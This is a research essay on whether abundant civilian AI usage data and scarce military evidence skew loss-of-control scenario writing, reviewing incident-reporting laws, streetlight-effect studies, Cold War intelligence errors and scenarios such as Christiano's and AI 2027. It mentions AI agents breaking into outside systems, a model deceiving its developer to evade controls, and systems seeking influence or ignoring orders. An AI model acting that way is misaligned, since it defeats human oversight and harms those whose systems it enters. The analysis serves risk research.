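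Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" means that the Act still covers the civilian uses of a model sold to both banks and armies, though it doesn't cover a targeting system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the supplier of an AI system that controls a city's power supply will have to report a serious failure. The supplier of a similar system at a naval base won't have to if that system is purely military.

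California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike the EU's law, it has no general military exclusion. But the duty applies only to developers, so an army that merely uses a model does not have to report incidents, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

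So far, these laws probably explain little of the difference in public evidence. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers outcomes such as death, serious damage to property, breaches of fundamental rights and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model's release. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might meet that test, but the Medicare breach would be hard to fit under either law. Reports also go to officials, and California exempts them from public-records requests. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised annual summaries, which should somewhat widen the gap between civilian and military evidence.

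The Pentagon has some reporting rules of its own. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) explains that some defence contractors must report qualifying cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, though nobody has publicly established whether that rule covered the Accenture case. ARI, an American AI policy group, also describes a legal provision for a Pentagon AI security framework that would cover incident reporting.

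In May 2026, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for the Pentagon to report and track AI incidents. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first of its kind, which suggests that the Pentagon had no equivalent. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House approved the programme on 22 July as part of the annual defence bill, and that the Senate had yet to begin debating its own version. The programme would help the Pentagon learn from its failures, but outsiders might never see the reports.

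### Does silence mean that there are few incidents?

There are decent reasons to think armed forces have had fewer incidents of this kind. They probably run far fewer autonomous agents than AI companies, which carry out enormous numbers of training and test runs. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of these runs. The Pentagon also keeps its secret and top-secret networks separate from the internet, which would make it much harder for an agent there to get into an outside organization's systems.

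Stricter testing and human approval may reduce the number further. A specialist interviewed in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says Claude operates only in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment and isn't connected to anything that can issue a weapon command. If so, Claude's output can do physical harm only if a person acts on it, as the officials who checked the report on the Chinese ship could have done sooner. But sources told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying the output, so the controls around Claude may not be typical.

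These reasons don't depend on whether journalists have looked for military incidents, and the lack of reports adds little to them, as the civilian cases show. Until July, none of the break-ins described here was public, although several had already happened without the victims or the developers noticing. Developers found them by searching transcripts on a huge scale after an outside company caught one attack. No armed force has said publicly that it has done such a search.

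Even if the military found an incident, it could easily keep it secret. The Pentagon declined to discuss details of both the network and the ship, citing policy or operational security. A cybersecurity consultant told WIRED that contractors can fear losing work if they disclose a breach. Victims of a military agent are also less likely to expose the problem. Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in, and OpenAI could then compare the attack with what it had asked its models to do. If a military hacking agent strayed beyond its orders inside an enemy's network, the enemy would see an ordinary attack, because only the attacker would know the agent's orders.

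Anthropic published how many agent runs it had searched, what it had looked for and how many incidents it had found. If an armed force did the same and found none, that would be real evidence that incidents were rare, unlike a mere absence of reports.

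## Whether uneven data misdirects researchers: experiments and cases from other fields

Armed forces publish almost nothing like the AI companies' incident reports, but this imbalance matters only if it changes what researchers do or believe. The most direct test of whether uneven data can do this comes from economics. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of the effect, tested it on volunteers and then looked for it in the history of genetics. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the figures below come from its June 2025 revision.

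### How a good option can hide a better one

In the model, each member of a group chooses a project, sees how everyone's choices turned out, and then chooses again. Projects have a low, medium or high payoff. Everyone knows how common each payoff is, but not which projects have it. If several people choose the same project, each gets the full payoff, much as several laboratories can build on one discovery.

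One of the paper's examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unexplored project is worth 3.6 on average. With no data, each person tries a different project in the first round, and all five move to the best one in the second. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and each person can expect a total of about 14.6 over the two rounds.

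Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6. Anyone who chooses it twice gets 12. Someone who tries an unknown project first can expect 3.6 from it. In the second round she has a 20% chance of getting 15 and otherwise takes the 6, so she can expect 7.8. Her expected total is 11.4, which is less than she would get from the known project. Everyone reasons the same way, so nobody explores, and each person ends up with 12 instead of 14.6.

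The group could have averaged about 15.4 each, better than with no data, if one person had taken the known project and the other four had tried the unknown ones. But each explorer would risk a poor first round for a discovery that everyone shares, so each person prefers to let someone else explore.

Partial data therefore leaves the group worse off when the known project is good enough that a lone explorer would lose by leaving it, but poor enough that the group would gain if people explored. With the other numbers in the example fixed, the known project's value must be between about 5.5 and 7.5. Learning that a project is worthless does little harm, because people avoid it, and learning which project is best helps everyone.

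To test whether people behave this way, Hoelzemann and colleagues had 180 participants from a Vienna student pool play an online game in December 2024. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz (the least valuable gem), a ruby or a diamond (the most valuable). In some rounds, the researchers revealed one of the gems before anyone chose.

When a group was shown a ruby, the share of hidden mountains it explored was 39 percentage points lower than in groups that saw nothing. In rounds that contained a diamond, its chance of finding one was 56 percentage points lower. Earnings fell by only about 5%, because a ruby is a decent prize and a newly found diamond pays the rest of the group only in the second round. When the researchers paid only the first three people to choose a mountain, the drop in exploration roughly halved and the loss of earnings was no longer detectable.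 When they paid only the first person, revealing a ruby made no difference to exploration.

### The search for disease genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues compare two inherited diseases as a real-world example. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. Scientists pursued that lead and identified the true cause, a different gene, only in 1999. Early research on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and had found the gene responsible by 1991.

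The researchers then compared thousands of diseases, using a database that scores published links between genes and diseases by the strength of the evidence. For diseases where the best link found by 2000 was middling, scientists were 10.5 percentage points less likely to find a strong one by 2019 than for diseases where all the early links were weak. They also took 1.7 years longer on average. The paper's introduction gives larger effects, of 16 points and 2.8 years, for a smaller set of diseases. The smaller figures match the detailed results, and the larger ones may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis.

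Some diseases may have no strong gene to find, which would produce the same pattern even if scientists made no mistake. To rule this out, the researchers used the fact that scientists tend to start with genes shared with mice, which are cheaper to study. Whether those genes are middling leads for a given disease should be a matter of luck. With this method, the researchers estimate the effect at 60 percentage points and 16 years. That is much larger than in the simple comparison, which is a reason for caution. If more of a disease's shared genes are middling, fewer of them can be strong, so the disease may have had fewer strong genes to find.

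A more convincing comparison includes only diseases for which scientists had found a strong gene by 2019. Even among these, the discovery took longer when the early lead was middling. Diseases with no strong gene to find therefore can't explain the whole delay, though its exact size remains uncertain.

### Choosing where to search and judging what is likely

Players who took the ruby knew that each of the other mountains had a one-in-five chance of hiding a diamond, and they still had a good reason to take the ruby. The experiment therefore shows that data can narrow a search even when nobody's beliefs are wrong. Someone writing about loss of control instead has to judge how likely each route is, and the game didn't test whether people overrate a danger because they have more data on it.

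The result applies more directly to researchers who are choosing what to study. For a doctoral student, civilian usage logs are like the ruby, since she can be fairly sure they will yield a paper, while a year spent on military targeting might produce nothing. If her colleagues make the same choice, the field will gather little new military evidence. A scenario writer could then read all the published research carefully and still get a lopsided picture.

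But where secrecy would keep the military records closed anyway, researchers lose nothing by staying with the civilian logs. They lose the most where outsiders could gather military evidence but don't. For example, outsiders could look for AI-written text in military publications or test how officers respond to bad advice from an algorithm.

### Which countries climate researchers study

Uneven access can affect a whole literature. In *The Streetlight Effect in Climate-Conflict Research on Africa*, Hendrix (2017) analyzes Google Scholar results for climate research on African countries. Larger and more populous countries received more attention, but countries more exposed to climate change or less able to adapt to it did not. Former British colonies and countries with strong civil liberties also received more. Hendrix argues that this is because Britain left good colonial records, researchers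 speak English, and open, stable countries are easier to work in.

He then counted how often one journal, the *Journal of Peace Research*, mentioned each country in connection with climate change. Countries with more conflict deaths received more attention, but the correlation was 0.47, so deaths accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Tanzania had 61 battle deaths between 1989 and 2015 and received almost as much attention as Somalia, which had nearly 700 times as many. At the same level of conflict, former British colonies received about 73% more attention than other countries.

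Hendrix points out that the imbalance could be justified if climate-related conflict were more common in former British colonies, though he knew of no systematic research showing that. The imbalance can also affect policy advice. The UN's climate panel had concluded that community-level adaptation is crucial where governance is weak, and 75% of the evidence for this came from former British colonies.

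In 2018 Courtland Adams and colleagues looked for similar patterns worldwide. From 5,938 search results they selected 124 articles that linked climate change to violent conflict in a named place, and counted the places. Kenya and Sudan were mentioned most often, with 11 mentions each. Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths received almost three times as many mentions as others, after adjusting for factors such as population and climate exposure. None of the ten countries most exposed to climate change, or of the ten ranked highest on a separate index of climate risk, was among the ten most-studied countries. Eleven of these twenty, including Haiti and the Philippines, did not appear in the articles at all. Adams and colleagues concluded that the literature overstates the link between climate change and conflict.

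Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepted that researchers' choice of countries was biased but not that this made their estimates too high. Studying more representative countries might weaken or strengthen the apparent link between climate and conflict, and nobody can tell which from a count of the countries already studied. He also objected that the count treats every article about a country as evidence of that link there. One article that Adams and colleagues had cited as an example studied land conflicts in Mali and found no effect of climate.

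Hsiang's *Comment in Nature* summarises a letter in which he and Marshall Burke similarly complained that the analysis offers no evidence of biased results. Members of the original team answered Levy in Ide, Barnett and Detges (2018), *Reply to ‘Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate–conflict claims’*. Hendrix (2018), who had peer-reviewed the original study, wrote in *The Sophomore Curse* that he found its evidence of a streetlight effect compelling but thought the broader literature still established that climate and conflict are connected. He noted that the large statistical studies include peaceful places and periods as well as wars. In his view, a field can have a blind spot even if every study in it is sound.

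*Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research* (Hendrix and Poinsatte, 2019) re-tested the findings the following year, measuring attention through Google Scholar searches of leading journals instead of a hand-picked set of articles. It found an even stronger streetlight effect. It also found that countries more exposed to climate stress received more attention, whereas Adams and colleagues had found no such tendency. The preference for convenient countries therefore seems robust, but the supposed neglect of the most exposed ones depends on how attention is measured.

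These studies are closer to the problem of AI scenarios than the gem game is, because they cover real researchers choosing what to study. They also suggest that researchers are drawn both to subjects that are easy to study and to dramatic ones. Climate researchers favoured former British colonies, which are easier to study, but also countries with many battle deaths. In AI, civilian settings are easier to study, but drama may draw researchers to military ones, so it isn't obvious in advance which they will favour overall.

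Levy's objection also applies to AI. A writer whose evidence is mostly civilian won't necessarily rate civilian delegation as more dangerous than military delegation. She might be reassured to read that people were involved in most of an AI agent's actions, but imagine the worst about military use because she has no such figure for it.

### What security companies report

In cybersecurity, as in civilian AI, private companies supply most of the public evidence. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) studied how often security companies covered attacks on civil society, such as journalists, dissidents and human rights groups. They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres.

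Only 82 of the 629 company reports, or 13%, discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Only eight tracked the targeted use of commercial spyware, which governments buy to break into people's phones. The companies blamed China, Russia or Iran in 35 of the 40 cases where they named a government behind an attack on civil society. In the independent reports, those three countries accounted for only 6 of 17 cases, and the rest included Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

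Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute this to money. The companies publish free reports largely to advertise paid services, so they prefer to write about sophisticated attacks on the kind of organisation that might become a customer. A Tibetan activist group can't afford those services and often falls for simple tricks that wouldn't impress potential customers.

The 13% figure alone doesn't prove that the companies under-report these attacks, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The independent reports don't show that share either, since their authors specialise in civil society and have the opposite bias. Many of these reports come from Citizen Lab, a research group that Deibert directs.

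Comparing reports on the same hackers avoids some of this problem. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one campaign linked to APT28, a Russian military hacking group, and 36% in another. If those campaigns were typical, nearly every thorough report on APT28 should have mentioned such victims. Of 57 company reports on the group, 15 did, and two made them the priority. Five company reports on another group, which had attacked Tibetan activists, didn't mention civil society, although one listed a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name among its technical data without discussing what it meant.

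Maschmeyer and colleagues also argue that the skewed reports affected what experts believed. Scholars and officials had concentrated on infrastructure attacks and large-scale espionage, and Russia's interference in the 2016 American election surprised most of them. This case is more relevant to scenario writing than anything in the gem game because it concerns which dangers people took seriously. However, the evidence is only suggestive, since experts can be surprised for many reasons and the researchers acknowledge that their data don't allow a causal analysis.

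Their history of the field also complicates the argument. For nearly two decades before the companies began publishing, scholars had little data, and many of them predicted destructive cyberwar. The company reports, though biased, helped later scholars show that states mostly used hacking for espionage and sabotage. Skewed evidence can therefore be better than none, since people without data don't necessarily ignore a subject and may instead assume the most dramatic version of it.

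The direction of the bias also differs from the one suspected in AI. Security companies reported heavily on attacks against governments and large firms and neglected attacks on ordinary citizens, so the attacks closer to war were better documented. AI companies, by contrast, have a commercial reason to publish about office work and programming. In either field, it's worth asking what a company sells before treating its reports as representative of what happens.

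### The missile gap

Nobody knows the true distribution of hacking victims or of climate-related conflicts, so these studies can show skewed attention but can't measure the resulting error. But outsiders eventually learned roughly how large two secret Soviet weapons programmes had been.

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles ready for use in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, with photographs from new spy satellites, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the actual number at about four.

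The early estimates were based largely on how many missiles Soviet industry could build. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the lack of launch sites in the photographs could mean that there were none or that the planes hadn't flown over them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the higher estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Institutional interests may also have mattered, since the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and the Navy did from much the same evidence.

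Americans knew that the Soviet missile programme existed and could be catastrophic, so poor data didn't lead them to overlook it. Instead, they feared the worst where evidence was missing. Much the same could happen with military AI, since officials now boast about how many targets it helps them strike. Intelligence agencies could correct their mistake about Soviet missiles within months because satellites could photograph the launch sites. But a photograph wouldn't show whether an officer had checked an AI system's list of targets or merely approved it.

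### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the official story plausible. The dispute lasted until the 1990s, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible and researchers traced the victims to a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

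Western governments suspected that a weapons programme existed but greatly underestimated its size. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Later accounts of his debriefing say the programme was about ten times as large as British and American intelligence had believed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, put the workforce at about 60,000 at its height. These figures are less firm than those for missiles because they rely on defectors' statements rather than a comparison of two official estimates made in the same way.

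Military AI resembles this programme more than the missiles. Biopreparat's laboratories had civilian uses, as language models do. Outsiders learned the most from insiders who were willing to talk, as they have with Israel's use of AI in targeting. The leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, yet its cause remained in dispute for over a decade. If an AI system on a classified network exceeded its instructions and someone stopped it before it did any harm, outsiders might have no evidence that anything had happened.

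Both cases are famous because the estimates were so badly wrong, so they can't show how often secrecy misleads people or in which direction it usually does. They also concern how much of something existed, which is easier to estimate than how likely people are to lose control of it. But they rule out a simple correction, such as doubling the publicly known amount of military AI use.

Americans overestimated the missiles that the Soviet government boasted about, while Western governments underestimated the biological weapons it denied having. If military AI follows the same pattern, outsiders are more likely to overrate systems that officials advertise, such as Maven, and to underrate uses that no government admits to. Two cases from one country are thin support for this hypothesis, but it has the advantage of treating military AI as many separate programmes, some of which may be less important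 than they seem and others more important.

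## What writers of loss-of-control scenarios relied on

If uneven data had skewed thinking about loss of control, we would expect the best-known scenarios to rely on evidence of how people use AI, and to favour civilian settings more than that evidence justifies. Six texts from 2019 to 2026 provide a rough check. They were hand-picked because they are well known, and a different six might give a different result.

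### Where each text puts the danger

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how people might lose control without one system suddenly taking over. In the first half, companies, police forces and legislatures use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, drives down complaints and makes people feel safer, but eventually does so by hiding its own failures. In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well only until a large enough shock arrives. Armed forces appear late in the account, where Christiano lists a conflict between states as one of several possible shocks and imagines military leaders issuing an order that the automated system beneath them ignores.

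Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a civilian story and a military one. In the civilian story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and their competitors have to do the same. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities come to trade mainly with one another. Regulators can't keep track of the trades, and customers are too pleased with the cheap goods to object. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. In the military story, two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch gives four versions of the civilian story and two of the war story, and each war version is only a few sentences long.

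*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the source of the "flash war" comparison with the stock market, gives war more prominence. Its chapter on competition covers armed forces before companies. Kulveit and colleagues divide the danger among the economy, culture and the state. They discuss security forces only briefly, but give them an important role. If AI could predict and suppress unrest, people could no longer revolt as a last resort against a state that had stopped needing them.

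*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a company automates its own AI research and produces a model with goals nobody intended. In one of the two endings, the company continues because it fears a Chinese rival, and AI systems gain influence over the government and eventually kill almost everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a research review, and its definition of loss of control isn't tied to any particular setting.

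| Text | Date | Where people lose control | The military's part | Deployment evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | March 2019 | Companies, police, government | Ignored orders; war as a possible trigger | None |
| Critch | March 2021 | Networks of automated companies; attack-warning systems | A short story of its own | None |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | June 2023 | Armed forces, companies, AI laboratories | Comes first in the chapter on competition | A UN report, a leak, reported weapons use, a chatbot failure |
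| Kulveit and colleagues | January 2025 | Economy, culture, state | Part of the chapter on the state | Scattered examples; no usage logs or adoption surveys |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | An AI company, then government | An arms race that discourages stopping | No usage data among the inputs they list |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2026 | Any setting | No separate role in the definition | National adoption rates |

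Two of the six texts, one by Christiano and one by Kulveit and colleagues, are mainly about civilian delegation. Critch also writes mostly about civilian delegation but treats war as a parallel case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats war at least as seriously as business, and the remaining two texts don't fit either type. Civilian delegation is therefore common in this small set but not dominant.

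### Scenarios that came before the data

Christiano and Critch wrote their scenarios before any company published usage logs, so those logs can't have inspired them. Christiano posted his on 17 March 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He worked at OpenAI then, but the company had not yet begun selling access to its models, so it had no customer logs for him to study privately either. Critch posted his stories on 31 March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT's release.

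*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, was published in January 2025, shortly before Anthropic launched its Economic Index on 10 February. The latest access date in its reference list is 23 January. Smaller collections of chatbot conversations had been public since 2023, but the paper cites none of them.

The idea is also much older than the paper. Kulveit and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described a future in which evolutionary pressures slowly erode what people value. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined automated companies forming a self-sufficient part of the economy. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described competition pushing institutions to hand control to AI step by step. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

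This rules out the simplest version of the suspicion, that detailed records of chatbot use led people to invent civilian-delegation scenarios, but civilian evidence could have influenced them in other ways. Consulting firms were already surveying companies about AI in 2019. More importantly, writers can know about product recommendations and automated trading without a dataset, because they see the first every day and read about the second in the news. They are much less likely to have seen an army plan an air strike. Christiano compares the early stages of his scenario with corporate lobbying, which most of his readers would recognise. This familiarity could favour civilian settings even if nobody published usage logs.

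The dates also show only where the idea came from. Someone who read Christiano in 2019 and doubted him might have changed her mind in 2026 after seeing in the logs how many decisions people leave to coding agents. If she now writes about civilian delegation, the logs have influenced her even though the idea didn't come from them.

### Incentives or adoption figures

A stricter test is whether a writer's argument would hold up without its evidence of deployment. Christiano's would, because he cites none. He argues that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, and poorly for goals they can't, such as helping that person work out whether the candidate deserves the vote. Machine learning widens this gap by making trial and error much more powerful. His argument is about what the technology is good at and what institutions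 reward, so adding adoption rates in 2019 would not have strengthened it.

Later data can still test Christiano's scenario, because he relied on a prediction about deployment. He says the scenario assumes fairly broad deployment of AI, which he thinks becomes less likely the faster the technology advances. If companies adopted AI widely but kept people in charge of the decisions, that would count against the scenario.

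Critch's argument depends even less on who uses AI. He compares the danger to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The person in front may change several times without affecting where the group ends up. Critch thinks competition between companies works the same way. The versions of his story differ in whether managers or engineers automate their jobs first, and in whether banks fall behind or automate themselves. People lose control in all of them because the faster company wins at each step.

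The only real statistics in his stories are about house building. In the fastest version, AI-run organisations hire about 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total, and use robots to help them build 10,000 free houses a day, roughly matching the global rate of urban construction. He gives no comparable numbers for the war. So better civilian statistics may have made a civilian story more detailed without persuading its author that companies are more dangerous than armies. Readers could still find that story more convincing because of its detail.

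Kulveit and colleagues cite two economic figures to show how much the economy still depends on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Their argument would be only slightly weaker without these figures, since hardly anyone doubts that people do most of the work and most of the buying. It depends mainly on the claim that companies which insist on close human oversight will lose to companies that don't.

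That claim is a prediction about competition, not a summary of what firms have done. Evidence that closely supervised companies make fewer expensive mistakes and grow faster would weaken it. Better civilian data therefore makes the civilian scenario easier to refute as well as easier to illustrate. Outsiders would have to wait for evidence from wars to test the parallel claim that states relying on people for defence will fall behind.

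Kulveit and colleagues don't treat the existing civilian data as sufficient either. They ask for new measures of how much influence people still have, including measures of AI's role in security forces, law and policymaking. They would be unlikely to ask for data on security forces, one of the least documented areas of AI use, if they had assumed that the well-documented areas were the only ones that mattered.

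### A text with more evidence on war than on business

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is a counterexample to the suspected bias, because its section on military competition cites several reported uses or tests of AI. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In 2021 Israel reportedly used a swarm of AI-guided drones in combat. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and suggested that the system might later strike back without human involvement.

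The paper's discussion of how competition undercuts safety at companies relies mainly on older industrial failures: the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Boeing's flawed flight-control software, and Ford's rush to sell the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. The only examples involving modern AI concern Microsoft. In an internal email, an executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems the company could fix later, and the company's chatbot threatened users within weeks of its launch.

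In a 2023 paper, written before the large published usage studies, military deployment was better illustrated than civilian use. This may be because weapons that seem to choose their own victims get more news coverage than a company's purchasing software. Military use is harder to observe, though, and the thin evidence may have led the paper to trust a doubtful case too much. It states that fully autonomous drones were "likely first used" in Libya in 2020 and describes one as operating without human oversight, but the UN panel's report never established that.

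The paper also uses history to fill gaps in the current record. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine under attack were ready to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait. The story remained classified for decades, so writers in 1970 couldn't have used it as an example of one person preventing a nuclear war. Today's writers may likewise be missing their best military examples.

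*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes its main argument about the military race with a hypothetical calculation, which does not depend on the Libyan drones or any of the other cases. In the calculation, leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. If they see defeat as the end of their state, they may accept the first risk, even if losing control could mean human extinction.

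### What the authors of *AI 2027* used instead

Scenario writers can rely heavily on data other than records of how AI is used. Kokotajlo and colleagues list trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and their own forecasting record as the basis for their scenario. In a war game, people play the parts of governments or companies and respond to one another's moves, which can generate ideas about a conflict without leaked documents.

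These inputs could produce a different streetlight effect. Researchers publish many measurements of how well AI models write code, and former employees know how an AI company works, so it is easier to write a detailed scenario about a company automating its own research than about a ministry or an army losing control. If *AI 2027* is biased, the bias would be towards scenarios set in AI laboratories rather than in civilian life generally.

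Detail is also a poor guide to how likely an author thinks something is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific course of events is useful even if it is unlikely. He and his co-authors tried to be as plausible as they could at their chosen level of detail. Christiano similarly warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be improbable. A long story about companies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its author expects control to fail there, and page counts can't show that authors gave one setting too much weight.

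If abundant civilian data pulled writers towards civilian delegation, the effect should be clearest in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises published evidence, including national adoption rates. Yet the report excludes gradual reliance on AI from its definition of loss of control and discusses it separately, as a risk to human autonomy. That definition largely excludes Christiano's slow scenario, even though the report's writers had access to far more civilian data than he did.

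### What researchers believed in 2020

Asking researchers how likely they find each scenario is a better way to learn what weight they give it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did this in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 people, mostly at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and estimate how likely each of several explanations was.

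The survey offered five explanations and an "other" option:

- A single hostile system rapidly becomes capable of taking over the world.
- Many systems that seek influence fail together, as in the second half of Christiano's post.
- AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, as in the first half of his post.
- A war between people, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe.
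- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The median answers for all five named scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The averages were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". Researchers as a group therefore rated war about as likely as the slow scenario that most resembles civilian delegation. If they had been neglecting military dangers in favour of familiar civilian ones, the estimates for war should have been lower.

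But respondents disagreed strongly despite the even result. Every option got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios no more than 10% each. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (certainty like that of a dice roll). The equal medians show that the group had no shared favourite, not that respondents agreed the dangers were equal.

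The definition of war also limits the comparison, because the immediate cause had to be deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Critch's flash war, which starts with a malfunction, would fit this definition badly. A respondent who feared that kind of accident might have put it under "other", so the answers for war probably don't capture everything respondents believed about military loss of control.

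Clarke and colleagues found that respondents rated the hostile-superintelligence scenario about as likely as the rest, although it had received far more scrutiny. Many of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. The amount written about a danger was therefore already a poor measure of how likely specialists thought it was, years before usage data could have distorted either.

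The people who replied to the survey may have differed from the 44% who didn't. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises this objection to earlier surveys of AI experts, because people who found the subject silly might not have bothered to answer. That problem is smaller here because everyone on the list already worked on AI safety or governance. But such a narrow list may have included few people who knew much about armed forces.

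### After the data arrived

If usage logs influenced the field, scenarios about civilian delegation should have become more common after early 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* lists four accounts of gradual disempowerment, and their 2025 publication dates seem to fit, but at least two of the four were begun before the Economic Index existed. Atoosa Kasirzadeh circulated hers in January 2024. It describes AI-related damage to economic and political structures accumulating until some event triggers a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues also finished theirs before the Index was released.

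The change may have started earlier still. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said that since entering the field they had come to think a sudden takeover by a single system less likely. Clarke and colleagues point out that respondents may have come to expect a different catastrophe first, rather than finding a fast takeover less plausible in itself. Either way, researchers were already moving towards a wider range of scenarios when hardly anyone outside a few companies had used a large language model.

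Military accounts also became more numerous in 2025 and 2026, when the papers on military cyber agents, wars between smaller powers and arms control for military AI appeared. *AI 2027*, perhaps the most widely discussed scenario of the period, centres on an arms race and includes no slow drift into dependence. Counting these titles wouldn't settle whether civilian or military accounts gained ground, because the whole field was growing and nobody has defined which papers to include.

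Even a clear increase in civilian scenarios would be hard to attribute to published logs, because AI agents became much more capable over the same months, which gave people more reason to expect firms to delegate to them. A researcher could sort every loss-of-control paper from 2023 to 2026 by setting and check whether the increase was concentrated among those that cite the logs. If it was just as large among papers that never mention them, the better agents would be the more likely cause.

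Repeating the 2020 survey with the same questions would also help. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible, so little is known about what researchers have believed since the first usage reports. They may now find the slow scenario more plausible than war, or less plausible.

### Other reasons to write about companies

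Writers could have produced many civilian scenarios for several reasons other than biased data. The simplest is that civilian life involves more people. Far more people use ChatGPT alone than work for the US defence department, and most people depend on companies and public offices for their income, food and medical care. A writer who asks how humanity as a whole could lose its influence has good reason to start there, even if armies control more destructive power. But this doesn't show that civilian delegation is the likelier danger, since a military disaster might need only a few users.

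Many authors also work in or near AI companies. Christiano and Kokotajlo both worked as researchers at OpenAI. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, another member of the project works for an investment firm that invested early in Anthropic. Such people know far more about AI laboratories than about military headquarters or intelligence agencies. That could explain why *AI 2027*, which cites experience at OpenAI as an input, begins inside a company.

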